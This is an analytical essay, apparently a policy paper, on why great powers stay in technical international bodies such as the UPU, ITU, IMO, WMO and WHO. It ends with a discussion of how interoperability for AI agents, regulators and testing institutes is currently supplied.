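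The victory raised postage for American exporters, because several countries responded with higher charges on mail from the United States and the Postal Service passed the increases on. One company told the GAO that it had stopped mailing goods abroad because a $20 product might now cost the customer more than $60 with postage. Some exporters switched to foreign posts with offices in the United States. Those posts could still use their own countries' lower dues, so the Postal Service lost business.

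### The suspension of August 2025

The United States later disrupted inbound mail far more abruptly, without giving notice to the UPU. On 29 August 2025, it ended its duty exemption for small parcels. Postal traffic to the United States that day was 81 per cent lower than a week earlier, according to UPU data, because many foreign posts had suspended their services.

The Trump administration's 2025 policy shows how much disruption an American government would accept, though it was not a partial exit as defined earlier, because UPU members remain free to set their own customs duties. In 2019 Hussein had warned of "total disruption" if the United States left. The administration accepted something close to that for incoming goods in order to collect duties and close a route for cheap imports, and it kept the policy when the mail stopped.

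The comparison with 2019 is imperfect. American mail to other countries kept moving in 2025, and ordinary letters and documents were exempt from the new duties, so soldiers and overseas voters had less to fear than they would have from an exit. Americans were also receiving far fewer packets by post than before 2020. The UPU helped repair the damage by giving postal services a tool to calculate and collect the duty in advance. The United States would have had less claim on that help after an exit.

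### Whether exit was too costly or the threat paid

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard vocabulary for this kind of dispute in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A dissatisfied customer or member can leave (*exit*) or complain and press for change from within (*voice*). Voice is more effective when the organisation knows that the member might leave. But a member who can leave very easily has little reason to complain, so Hirschman thought voice worked best when exit was possible but not too attractive. *Loyalty* to an organisation can delay exit and give voice time to work.

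The United States had spent about two decades seeking change from within the union. According to its postal regulator, terminal dues had failed to cover the cost of delivering inbound letter mail since the 1998 fiscal year, and the reforms that began in 1999 had raised them only gradually. Within a year of receiving a notice of withdrawal, the members gave the United States the right to set its own rates. Hussein said that the issue had troubled the UPU for a very long time and that the threat had brought it to a head. In a letter quoted by Keaten, the US Chamber of Commerce went further, claiming that the debate "would never have materialized" without the threat. But the Chamber was praising a policy it supported, and some change was already under way with the Istanbul reforms. The threat probably affected the speed of the 2019 reform more than its direction.

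That the threat worked doesn't mean the United States could have left cheaply. Suppose the other members would have lost 100 if it left, and the reform would cost them 20. They would do better to agree if they thought the chance of an American exit was above 20 per cent. In general, they should concede if

*p* > *c* / *L*,

where *p* is the chance they assign to exit, *c* is the cost of the concession and *L* is their loss if the state leaves. A threat can therefore succeed even if the other members think it is probably a bluff.

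Both *c* and *L* favoured the United States. Its exit would have cut other countries' exporters off from a very large market, at least temporarily. Other members gave up fairly little by conceding, because many wanted higher rates too. Gao Hongtao, of China's postal bureau, expected China to pay almost three times as much in terminal dues, but thought the overall effect would be small because China would also receive more. The threat was also fairly credible. Governments carry out only about one exit threat in ten, but Trump had already given formal notice, and his administration had left UNESCO and the treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles.

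Norway, a small importer with the same complaint, would have had much less influence on its own. Its mail matters less to Chinese exporters, so *L* would be small and the members could refuse its demands even if they fully believed its threat to leave. Norway benefited because the United States shared its complaint.

Both readings could be correct, because one concerns what the United States would have done if the Congress had refused, and the other concerns why the members agreed.

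| | The threat caused the reform | The reform would have come about as soon anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States would have left** | A serious threat that paid | A timely reform that prevented an exit |
| **The United States would have stayed** | A bluff that paid | An empty threat |

The evidence favours the left-hand column, since the regular timetable offered no new rates before 2022. It doesn't settle which row is right, because we can't be sure whether Trump would have left without a deal. The gaps in the Postal Service's plans suggest that leaving would have been disruptive, and the White House had promised from the start to withdraw the notice if talks succeeded. But staying without a deal would have required Trump to revoke the notice publicly and get nothing for it. He might also have reasoned that the United States could leave, see how bad the disruption was, and rejoin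 by declaration. It seems more likely than not that he would have let the notice take effect, but this is a judgement about one president rather than about how disruptive leaving would have been.

American records could show more clearly whether the threat was a bluff. The most useful would be a White House paper written before the Geneva meeting that set out what to do if the meeting failed. An order to revoke or replace the notice would suggest a bluff, while an order to let it take effect would suggest that the United States was ready to leave. It would also help to know how many replacement agreements other posts had signed with the Postal Service by September 2019. If these covered most of its mail, leaving would have been less disruptive than its public warnings implied. If it had almost none, a decision to leave would have meant accepting the disruption that Hussein predicted.

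Other governments' records could show whether the American threat caused the reform or only brought it forward. The threat caused it if officials in Beijing or Berlin changed their position after October 2018 and cited the American notice as the reason, but only brought it forward if they had already decided to support self-declared rates at the 2020 Congress. We can't tell which happened from the 57 votes for Option B, because the ballot was secret and the delegates voted after the threat.

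The American decision to stay in 2019 doesn't show that the United States needed the UPU enough to accept rules it disliked, because the members had removed its main grievance before the deadline. The UPU's absence from the American withdrawal list of January 2026 is ambiguous for the same reason, since by then the United States had been setting its own rates for more than five years. A future dispute could provide a clearer test. If the United States gave notice again over a demand that most members found too expensive to meet, and it stayed after they refused, a good explanation would be that it had too much to lose by leaving.

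## Other reasons great powers stay: influence, loose obligations and low cost

The postal dispute never showed whether the United States would accept rules it disliked in order to keep its mail connections. Great powers may also stay in these bodies for reasons other than the connections they would lose by leaving. They may want a say in the rules, be able to refuse the ones they dislike, or pay too little for their governments to object. The work may also attract too little political interest to cause disputes. Any of these could keep great powers in for a long time even if leaving did no harm, so the useful cases are those where the explanations predict different outcomes.

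### Influence and the contests for office at the ITU

A state that leaves gives up its vote and its chance of holding office, while its rivals keep theirs. American officials have worried about this most at the ITU, which Zhao Houlin of China led for eight years, until the end of 2022. Kristen Cordell of CSIS, an American think tank, considered his tenure very favourable to Chinese companies, according to RBC's *Кандидат России проиграл выборы главы Международного союза электросвязи*. The Chinese equipment maker Huawei submitted about 2,000 proposals on international standards in that time. But the number of proposals is a poor measure of influence, because members don't adopt all of them and most ITU standards are voluntary.

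The United States ran no candidate against Zhao in 2018. By 2022 it treated the post as a matter of prestige, according to PISM, a Polish foreign-policy institute. Secretary of State Antony Blinken asked other governments to support Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American who ran the ITU's development bureau. She beat Rashid Ismailov of Russia by 139 votes to 25, according to the ITU (2022). The Trump administration backed her for a second term as part of its competition with China, the same year it listed 66 bodies to leave. On 12 November 2026 she won 164 of the 173 votes cast, according to an ITU statement carried by Business News This Week (2026). At most nine delegations withheld their support, so China can't have campaigned much against her.

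The American government clearly wanted the post, but holding the top job can't be what keeps the United States in these bodies. Communications Daily's *American Bogdan-Martin Elected as First Woman to Lead ITU* (2022) noted that no American had led the ITU since 1965, and the United States remained a member throughout those 57 years. No American has ever been Secretary-General of the WMO or the IMO either.

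Russia is a harder test because it lost offices it was used to holding. In 2018 it came second in its region in the election to the ITU Council, which governs the organisation between conferences, with 136 votes. In 2022, seven months after the invasion of Ukraine, it won only 73 votes and came sixth of seven candidates for five seats. Government sources quoted in HotNews.ro's *Bogdan Aurescu, ministrul Afacerilor Externe* said that Russia had never before failed to win a seat. PISM said only that it was the first time in at least four terms. The Russian candidate for the Radio Regulations Board, which hears complaints of radio interference, also lost.

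Two years later, some forty countries supported a Ukrainian move to keep Russians out of the leadership of the ITU study groups, which draft technical standards, from 2025 to 2028. According to Perepechko's *The Russians will not be able to lead the International Telecommunication Union*, the Ukrainian ministry behind the move announced that Russians would now be able to observe the research but not influence it. This is probably an exaggeration, since a member can submit proposals to a group without chairing it.

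Russia is also missing from the Council elected on 16 November 2026, although the other four permanent members of the Security Council have seats (Business News This Week, 2026). Eight countries stood for the five seats in Russia's region (Prompt Media, *România a câștigat cel de-al 9-lea mandat în Consiliul ITU*, 2026), and the same five won as in 2022. It is unclear whether Russia stood and lost or did not stand. Either way, it will have been off the Council for eight years by the end of 2030.

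Russia does not appear to have threatened to leave over any of this. Instead, it has refused to cooperate on particular matters. Some of the satellite jamming that the Radio Regulations Board told it in 2024 to stop came from Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, according to Bloomberg's *Russia Used Exclave of Kaliningrad to Disrupt EU Satellites* (2024). The following year Russia told the ITU that it would no longer acknowledge complaints from European governments whose satellites had both civilian and military uses, according to The Moscow Times' *European Satellites Are Fair Game for Jamming Over Ukraine War, Russia Says* (2025). Yet Russia evidently still sees some value in the procedure, because in April 2026 it filed its own complaint with the Board, listed as ITU's *Submission by the Administration of the Russian Federation regarding harmful interference*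 (2026).

This is fairly good evidence that a great power will stay in the ITU without holding office there. But Russia still votes at every conference of the full membership, so its case doesn't show that a great power would stay with no influence at all. Russian officials had also hoped for a larger role for the ITU. In 2021 Maksim Parshin, a deputy minister, proposed writing global rules for the internet there, and Russia may be waiting for a more favourable majority.

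Influence is a weak alternative to the network explanation, because leading a standards body is valuable only if other countries use its standards. If most of the world ignored the ITU's work, neither the United States nor China would campaign for its top job.

### Refusing a rule and staying

The ITU's treaties leave members considerable freedom. A 2012 conference in Dubai met to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on how telephone networks in different countries connect and charge each other. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted the new version to cover parts of the internet. The final text addressed network security and unsolicited bulk messages, and the conference attached a non-binding resolution giving the ITU a role in internet policy. American negotiators objected that governments could use these provisions to justify censorship.

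At the end of the conference 89 states signed the revised treaty, including China and Russia, and 55 did not, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France. The permanent members of the Security Council had split three to two against a treaty negotiated in their own organisation, with almost no consequences. The 1988 version still applied between the states that had not signed and all the others, and telephone companies kept connecting calls under their commercial contracts.

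States often attach reservations when they sign ITU treaties. Many reserve the right to take whatever measures they think necessary if another member's breach or reservation harms their own telecommunications. The ITU's constitution also leaves members "entire freedom" over their military radio installations, though it asks them to avoid harmful interference as far as possible. Great powers care a good deal about military radio, so this exemption removes what might otherwise have been their strongest reason to stay out.

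Loose obligations are not enough to keep members, however. The United States has left the World Health Organization (WHO), even though governments are mostly free to ignore its advice on vaccines and outbreaks. It has also twice left the Paris Agreement, under which each country chooses its own target for greenhouse gas emissions. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's finding that exits have no consistent link to an organisation's authority supports this, although other researchers dispute the finding.

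Disputes at the ITU rarely become disputes about membership because members can refuse a rule. If the Dubai treaty had bound every member automatically, the American government would have had to accept it or leave the ITU. Instead, it could decline to sign and keep its satellite filings. A rule that a state can't escape by refusing it should therefore be more dangerous for an organisation, and the IMO has been trying to adopt one.

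### The fight over shipping emissions

In April 2025 IMO members approved the Net-Zero Framework, a plan to make ships pay for part of their greenhouse gas emissions. It set two yearly limits, one stricter than the other, on emissions per unit of energy used. A ship would pay $100 for each tonne emitted between the two limits and $380 for each tonne above the looser one. A ship with 1,000 tonnes between the limits and 500 above the looser one would owe $290,000 for the year.

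The framework would become part of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. Such an amendment needs a two-thirds majority, and then takes effect unless a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's tonnage, object. A single government can exempt itself by objecting, but it gains little. Under MARPOL, ports must not treat ships from countries outside the treaty more favourably than other ships. An American ship calling at Rotterdam could face the same rules whether or not the United States had accepted them, and most American trade travels on foreign ships. Leaving the IMO wouldn't help either, since American importers would still pay higher freight rates.

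The Trump administration therefore tried to stop the framework from inside the IMO. Before the adoption meeting in October 2025, it threatened visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions against countries that supported the plan. Saudi Arabia moved to postpone the decision for a year, and members agreed by 57 votes to 49. The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to end consideration of the framework, arguing that it would promote expensive fuels that were not available. Russia and a group of oil exporters also opposed the plan but asked for a consensus rather than an end to the talks.

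Members met again in London that spring and kept the framework as the basis for negotiation. Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84* counted 59 countries that supported it and 51 that wanted to reopen it. If all 110 could vote on the amendment, adoption would take 74 votes, 15 more than the number of countries that supported the framework. *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the State Department claimed its diplomats had "successfully delivered" a path that protected American interests. The department named Liberia and Panama among its partners. Their ship registers give both countries unusual weight in any rule that depends on tonnage.

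The committee met again on 30 November. A working group had failed to agree on a text, and several delegations now argued that mandatory payments didn't belong in that part of MARPOL. The IMO used the day set aside for the adoption vote to continue negotiating, which pushed any adoption into 2027, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). By 3 December members were preparing to reopen both the fuel targets and the two-tier payment structure, Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*. The rules would then take effect in 2029 at the earliest instead of 2027. The committee still had to approve its report the next day.

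The IMO's obligations in this dispute were strict, and its work was controversial. The United States stayed because it had a better chance of defeating the framework with a vote than without one. This kind of influence is more practical than winning elections, since an outsider would have found it much harder to organise 51 countries. The United States has so far got much of what it wanted, as it did at the UPU. Nobody knows what it would do if members adopted the framework over its objection, but leaving would be a strange response, since ships would still have to pay the charge.

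Before the December meeting, 107 shipping organisations asked governments for a workable global framework because they expected that, without one, countries and regions would each impose their own charges.

### Low dues, and paying them late

Membership of the technical bodies is cheap for a great power. The table gives approximate American dues. The ITU dues have been thirty contribution units of 318,000 Swiss francs each. The UPU figure is an upper limit, which assumes that the United States pays no more than 22 per cent of the budget, its share at the United Nations.

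| Body | American dues per year | Has the United States left? |
|---|---|---|
| UN regular budget (2025) | About $800 million | No |
| WHO | $111 million on average | Yes, in January 2026 |
| WMO | About CHF 15 million | No |
| ITU | About CHF 9.5 million | No |
| UPU | At most CHF 9 million | No |

Cost does not explain well which bodies the United States leaves. The WHO's dues were more than twice those of the three technical bodies combined, which may have made leaving it more attractive. But the United States has stayed in the UN, by far the most expensive body in the table, while the list of 66 includes the lead and zinc study group and the cotton committee, which have small secretariats and cost very little. Dues were also the smaller part of what the United States paid the WHO. It gave about $570 million a year in voluntary contributions as well, according to the health department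 figures in The Independent's *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization*, and it could have stopped those without leaving.

Dues are also a small part of what participation costs. The United States spends far more on weather satellites than it pays the WMO, but it needs the satellites for its own forecasts and would keep them if it left. Leaving would therefore save little beyond its dues of about CHF 15 million a year.

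A government that wants to save even that much can stop paying. In October 2026 the WMO was reported to have received CHF 15.1 million from the United States. The payment covered the American dues for 2024 and preserved the American vote, while the dues for 2025 and 2026 remained unpaid. Withholding dues is a partial exit, and this payment shows how little a great power has to pay to keep its vote while doing so. If the United States went on settling only its oldest bill each year, it would keep its vote while permanently owing about CHF 30 million. The WMO would be short roughly two fifths of a year's budget, since the United States owes about a fifth of the dues each year.

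The United States pays other bodies late too, so the debt doesn't show that it undervalues weather cooperation. It also owes dues to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants and the destruction of old stockpiles. Under that organisation's treaty, a member loses its vote once its arrears reach two full years' contributions, so the same tactic would work there. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) describes reported limits on American funding for two leading non-proliferation agencies, both of which the State Department had identified as directly advancing national security. An inspectorate exists to solve a restraint problem, while the WMO mainly solves a coordination problem. If the United States underpays both, arrears don't reliably show what kind of benefit a body provides.

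Arrears may keep a member in an organization, but at UNESCO they led the United States to leave. It stopped paying in 2011, after UNESCO admitted Palestine and American law cut off the money. It lost its vote in 2013, gave notice in 2017 and left at the end of 2018. Without a vote, membership was worth less, and the debt kept growing, so leaving became a little more attractive each year. The October payment prevented the same thing from happening at the WMO. American officials evidently thought a vote there was worth CHF 15.1 million, but they might not have paid much more.

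### A political quarrel at the ITU in 1982

Governments may quarrel less over postal and radio work because it is dull. This would explain why the United States has left UNESCO, which deals with education and culture, but not the ITU. Still, members can bring a quarrel into any organisation, as they did at the ITU in 1982 with the conflict over Lebanon.

Israel had invaded Lebanon that June. In September the International Atomic Energy Agency's general conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials. The American delegation walked out, and the United States suspended its participation until the following year. The ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference was meeting in Nairobi at the time, and several members proposed excluding Israel from it too. In October the Secretary of State, George Shultz, announced that the United States would stop participating in any UN body that excluded Israel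 and would withhold its payments. ITU members then voted narrowly against exclusion and condemned Israel's actions instead.

With this threat, the American government risked its satellite filings, its vote on the rules and its claim to protection from interference over another country's seat, an issue unrelated to radio frequencies. Taken at face value, the threat is a problem for the network explanation, because it suggests that a strong enough political grievance could outweigh the loss of these benefits. The walkout in September had made the threat believable.

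However, the United States had only suspended its participation in the atomic agency. It kept its membership and was back within months. It could have done the same at the ITU, where missing the conference would not have affected its existing frequencies. So it may have been threatening only a partial exit, which would have kept most of the network benefit intact, but the members gave way before the threat was tested.

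The same conference renewed its bar on South Africa's government, and the United States stayed. Both votes were about excluding a state for political reasons, so the United States' response depended on how much the American government cared about the state involved, not on the subject of the quarrel. A technical mandate makes such quarrels less frequent, because delegates at a radio conference spend most of their time on radio, but it gives no protection once a quarrel has started.

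These bodies can also put a contested subject in a separate organization. The WMO helped to set up the climate panel this way, so the United States could put the panel on its January 2026 list of organizations to leave and still stay in the WMO. At the WHO, one membership covered the work on both influenza and COVID-19, so the United States had no comparable way to leave only the disputed part.

### The American exit from the WHO

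The influenza network is the best reason to treat the WHO as a test of the network explanation. Flu viruses change constantly, so manufacturers need to know months ahead which strains to put in a vaccine. Laboratories in more than 130 countries collect samples from patients and send them to seven larger laboratories, one of them at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. Twice a year, experts from the network compare the results and recommend strains. Regulators and drug companies use these recommendations to license and produce vaccines (WHO, 2026).

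This is a network benefit as defined earlier. Each country that joins and sends samples gives every other member better information about the virus, much as a new weather station improves everyone's forecast. No country can replace the network alone, because the next dangerous strain may appear anywhere. If network benefits keep great powers in, the United States should have been reluctant to leave.

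The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO, and completed its withdrawal on 22 January 2026. President Trump blamed the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its lack of independence from its members' politics. His administration also complained that none of the organisation's nine chief executives had been American. The Independent reported that, at the time of the exit, officials admitted they had not yet settled how to replace some of the lost data that could warn of a new pandemic. They planned to get it through direct agreements with other countries. Lawrence Gostin, a public health lawyer at Georgetown University and a severe critic of the withdrawal, thought the United States was unlikely to reach more than a couple of dozen such agreements.

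Then, in late February, CDC scientists took part in the WHO's flu meeting anyway. About fifty researchers met in Istanbul, and the Americans joined by video, according to NPR's *Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table* (2026). The health department told NPR that the scientists would share surveillance data and help with the recommendations, but that its position on withdrawal had not changed. Jennifer Nuzzo, an epidemiologist at Brown University, took their presence as proof that such networks are irreplaceable. She may be right about the network, but that doesn't make membership irreplaceable, since the United States had left the organisation and still kept a place, though a lesser one, in the part it most needed.

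So the benefit was real, but the other members had little reason to withhold it and didn't. The American laboratory was one of only seven, and its absence would have hurt them too.

This only partly rescues the network explanation, because when Trump signed the withdrawal order in January 2025, nobody had promised him that American scientists would keep their access. As late as this February, it was uncertain whether they would join any WHO meeting. The government risked losing the flu data, though the others turned out to be accommodating. Either it thought exclusion unlikely, which is the weakness of the second premise for any great power, or it cared little about the data, in which case the fourth premise fails.

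The losses from a worse flu network are also slow and hard to trace. If a vaccine matches the winter's virus poorly, few patients will blame a withdrawal from the WHO, whereas an exporter whose parcels come back knows whom to complain to. Governments probably respond more to immediate losses whose victims can identify the cause, so the prospect of losing mail or satellite coordination would deter withdrawal more than the prospect of losing disease surveillance, even if disease surveillance matters more.

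Other members have partly replaced the American money. The WHO pays to ship the virus samples, and shipments fell in 2025 when the American contribution stopped. Laboratories and richer countries then helped, and the number of samples shared rose, according to Wenqing Zhang of the WHO, who has an interest in presenting the network as healthy.

### Which explanations compete

The cases don't support any one explanation throughout.

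| Case | Outcome | Explanations that fit | Explanations that fit badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia in the ITU since 2022 | Lost office and stayed | Network benefit, loose obligations, low cost | Influence through office |
| United States and the Dubai treaty, 2012 | Refused the treaty and stayed | Loose obligations | None clearly |
| United States in the ITU, 1982 | Threatened to withdraw over Israel | Contested politics | Network benefit, if the threat meant full exit |
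| United States in the IMO, 2025–2026 | Stayed and fought | Influence through votes | Loose obligations, uncontested mandate |
| United States in the WHO, 2025–2026 | Left | Contested politics, a benefit that others did not withhold | Loose obligations |

Most of them can be combined in the condition for staying from earlier, *N* + *R* > *D* + *B*, with one correction. *B* stood for the whole burden of the rules a state dislikes. But a state deciding whether to leave should count only the part of that burden that leaving would remove. Call this part *E*. The state then does better to stay if

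*N* + *R* > *D* + *E*.

Loose obligations make *E* small because a state that can refuse a rule doesn't need to leave to escape it. At the IMO, *E* is small for the opposite reason, because ports would apply the emissions rules to ships carrying American trade whether or not the United States was a member. Low dues reduce *D*, and the option of paying late reduces it further. Votes and offices belong in *N* because a state loses them by leaving and can't buy them elsewhere. A political quarrel raises *E* if the government objects to the association itself, as the Trump administration did with the WHO, because leaving removes that burden completely.

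The explanations imply different sizes of *N*. If *D* and *E* are both close to zero, a great power will stay even when the organisation gives it almost nothing that it couldn't replace. Its membership would then be a habit that a single serious grievance could end. This fairly describes the United States in the WMO, where most of the data would keep flowing after an exit and the dues are small enough to pay late. It fits the ITU less well, since Russia has been losing votes and receiving reprimands there for years and still brings its complaints to the Board.

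## What interoperability means for AI, and who supplies it now

An international AI agency would need to give great powers something they couldn't easily replace, such as the ITU's register of frequencies. One candidate is *interoperability*, the ability of systems, or of national rules, to work together without special arrangements for each pair. For AI, the word has three meanings. Technical interoperability lets a Canadian travel company's AI agent book a room through a Japanese hotel's agent. Regulatory interoperability lets health regulators in Brazil and Australia accept the same audit. Informational interoperability lets a testing institute in London warn its counterpart in Singapore about a flaw in a model that both countries use.

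Companies supply nearly all the technical kind. Governments supply some of the other two, mostly through small groups of regulators and testing institutes.

### How AI agents connect to tools and to each other

An *AI agent* is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, such as finding a supplier, comparing prices and placing an order. Until recently, if agents were built on different software, developers had to write new code for each pair that needed to share work, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). Linking every pair among fifty kinds of agent would have taken 1,225 separate connections (50 × 49 ÷ 2). Postal administrations had the same problem with bilateral treaties before 1874.

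Two sets of common rules now provide most of this interoperability. The American AI company Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to other software. A company connects a small program, called a server, to its calendar or database, and any agent that follows the protocol can then use it. By December 2025 developers had published more than 10,000 of these servers, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). Anthropic's competitors OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had also adopted MCP in their products. With a rival format, their agents could not have used those servers.

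The other protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), began at Google in 2025 and lets agents work with each other. An agent publishes an "agent card", a structured file that lists what it can do and how to reach it. A second agent reads the card, settles on a format for the exchange and hands over a task. Version 1.0 added signed cards, which let the second agent check cryptographically who issued them, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). A companion, the Agent Payments Protocol, can record evidence that a customer consented to a purchase. More than 60 payment and financial organisations supported it by April 2026.

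MCP and A2A now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, an American nonprofit that hosts open-source software. MCP moved there in December 2025 and A2A in August 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* does not list the payments protocol. The foundation's eight top-tier members at launch were all American companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and an Amazon employee chairs its governing board.

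The Agentic AI Foundation also has Chinese members. Huawei and Lenovo were among the members it announced in February (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Alibaba joined in August, and the foundation had 305 members by late October, when it announced that Ant Group had joined. Huawei belongs to the same standards group as Microsoft, even though the US government has restricted exports to Huawei since 2019. The foundation also lists the US Army and the government of New South Wales as associate members, a category that includes universities.

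These figures come from press releases, and a company can join a foundation without using its protocols much. But they show that American and Chinese firms found a common forum for agent standards without a treaty.

The specifications are public, so developers can build agents that follow the protocols without being members, even in a country that has none. Members have more say over later versions, which matters because the rules are still changing. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, the July 2026 version of MCP dropped the opening exchange that used to start each session and broke with the earlier standard. Companies had to decide whether to rewrite software that was less than two years old. A non-member would have faced the same choice with less warning and less influence over the design.

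The American government could still interfere, because the foundation is in the United States. If Washington ordered it to expel Chinese members, they could copy the published rules and continue without it. The two versions might then diverge, and developers would have to support both. Everyone would be worse off, but Chinese agents would still work immediately after the expulsion.

### What the formal standards bodies are doing

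The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private organisations made up of national bodies. Their joint committee on AI gives each national delegation an equal vote. It has published standards on terminology, risk management and the robustness of neural networks (Fort 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*). Companies can ignore these standards unless a law or a contract refers to them.

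The committee works too slowly to suit agent protocols. ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years, as Fort notes, while MCP was not yet two years old when its designers changed how connections begin. The two organisations also charge for most of their standards. This keeps out people who can't pay, but a government that left could still buy copies.

The ITU has been trying to expand its role. Its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) counts more than 470 AI standards and related publications, including those still in development. Many are about using AI inside telecommunication networks, for example to balance traffic or predict call quality. Others cover image compression and the environmental impact of AI. In newer work, the closest to agent interoperability, one ITU study group is drafting standards on identity management and security threats for AI agents,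 and another is working on how agents communicate. By the time the ITU issued this report, the stable version of A2A already included signed agent cards.

Fort considered the ITU a less promising venue for AI standards than ISO and IEC. She cited criticism that its procedures let through weak or politically motivated proposals, and that several major American companies had stopped taking part. She was writing in 2024, before the ITU began some of its work on agents, but companies have since built their agent protocols elsewhere.

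In November 2026 the ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha agreed to promote the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies". The 179 participating states also agreed to support international AI standards and to help developing countries build AI skills, according to IT-Online. None of these priorities would require a state to accept another country's agents or test results, or create a register of AI systems like the one for frequencies. The agreement requires little of any government, which probably made consensus easier. It gives the ITU a mandate to continue its work, and members can still use whatever protocols their companies prefer.

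The American government has mostly backed the companies' approach. In February 2026, its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, run by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The initiative supports industry-led standards and open protocols and funds research on agent security and identity. Many of the companies that write the protocols are also American, so the United States has a good outside option in this field.

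### When one regulator accepts another's test

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) defines regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between rules. This is broader than accepting another country's test results. Two countries could pass identical laws on AI in medical scanners and still insist that their own laboratories test each machine, so the manufacturer would have to pay for testing twice.

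Medical device regulation is a working example of acceptance. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States run a programme in which one audit of a manufacturer's quality system can satisfy all five. The programme covers makers of AI software that counts as a medical device, such as tools for finding tumours in X-rays. Each country still decides whether to approve the product. The five regulators set up the programme without founding an international agency.

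Suppose ten countries each required a $200,000 safety test for the same AI product. Its maker would spend $2 million on ten tests, or $200,000 if all ten countries accepted one. The saving is a network benefit because it grows with each country that joins, and members can withhold it by refusing test results from non-member countries. But $1.8 million is a small sum for a company the size of Google. It would matter much more to a start-up, which has less influence over whether its government leaves an international body.

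Regulators often have no foreign certificate to accept for general-purpose AI. Faveri and colleagues found no American federal law or regulation that applied to language models and agents as of October 2025. The European Union has an AI Act with extensive requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. The Act allows testing bodies outside the EU to assess products against European rules if their home country has an agreement with the EU. American testing bodies could do this under such an agreement, but the United States has no comparable federal test for the EU to recognise in return.

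Local rules don't fill the gap. New York City bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. But a company selling the same tool in Europe still has to meet the separate requirements of the AI Act.

Private certificates are easier to use across borders. A company can hire an accredited auditor to certify that its management of AI follows an ISO/IEC standard, and a customer in another country may accept the result, though governments don't have to. The certificate covers how the company manages its AI systems and doesn't establish that a particular model is safe.

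Faveri and colleagues argue that companies are now unsure which standards and frameworks to follow, and cite a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards related to AI. Google's charitable arm paid for the study, and Google would benefit from more uniform rules, but the size of the dataset supports the complaint. The problem is partly coordination, since many companies would accept any of several reasonable standards if they knew which one foreign regulators would choose.

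### Who shares test methods and warnings

Governments cooperate on testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. China was not one of its ten members at that point, which were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

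The members compare ways of measuring what AI models can do and how they fail. In 2025 several of them ran common tests on AI agents, partly to learn how much differences in method changed the results. Such tests are useful because two laboratories can get different results from the same model. If one let the agent try a task ten times and the other only once, the first would report a more capable model.

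The network has no treaty, so a member could stop attending without giving formal notice. Its published methods are open to anyone, so a state outside the network would mainly miss the unpublished discussions and the chance to influence the next test.

Fort's comparison of possible groupings helps explain why the network is small. She thought that safety thresholds and performance tests suited a few like-minded governments, which can agree quickly, while interface standards gained from the widest participation. If she is right, this is a problem for a worldwide agency, because companies already supply the interface rules that would benefit most from universal membership. Governments are better placed to develop the safety tests, but they may do so more easily without universal membership.

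Warnings about AI incidents are patchier. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes a searchable database of incidents that draws on news reports. The UN has a new scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, for which the ITU shares the secretariat. Both are forums for evidence and discussion. A government that discovered a dangerous flaw would probably call the company that made the model and a few trusted allies.

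### One purchase across a border

Suppose a bicycle shop in Ohio tells its AI agent to buy 50 leather saddles for no more than $2,000. The agent finds a manufacturer in Italy that takes orders through its own agent. The table traces the purchase and marks where one firm needs something from the other firm's government.

| Step | How it works | What the other government must do |
|---|---|---|
| Find the seller | The shop's agent reads the manufacturer's agent card on the web | Nothing, as long as it doesn't block the connection |
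| Check who the seller is | The agent verifies the signature on the card | Nothing for the signature; Italy's company register can confirm that the firm exists |
| Agree on the order | The two agents exchange messages | Nothing for the messages; European law must permit any transfer of personal data to the United States |
| Pay | The shop's consent goes with a card or bank payment | Allow its banks to deal with the other country |
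| Ship the saddles | A courier or postal service carries them | American customs must admit them |
| Settle a dispute | The firms go to court or arbitration | Its courts must enforce the result if the losing firm refuses to pay |

The signature shows only that the holder of a particular cryptographic key issued the card and that nobody has changed it since. A fraudster can also sign a card, so the shop's agent would have to connect the key to a registered company, perhaps through the company's website or a private firm that checks identities.

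Most of the government cooperation in the table has little to do with AI. Customs officers would treat the saddles the same way if a person had ordered them by telephone. If the shop bought a digital design and made the saddles in Ohio, there would be nothing to ship.

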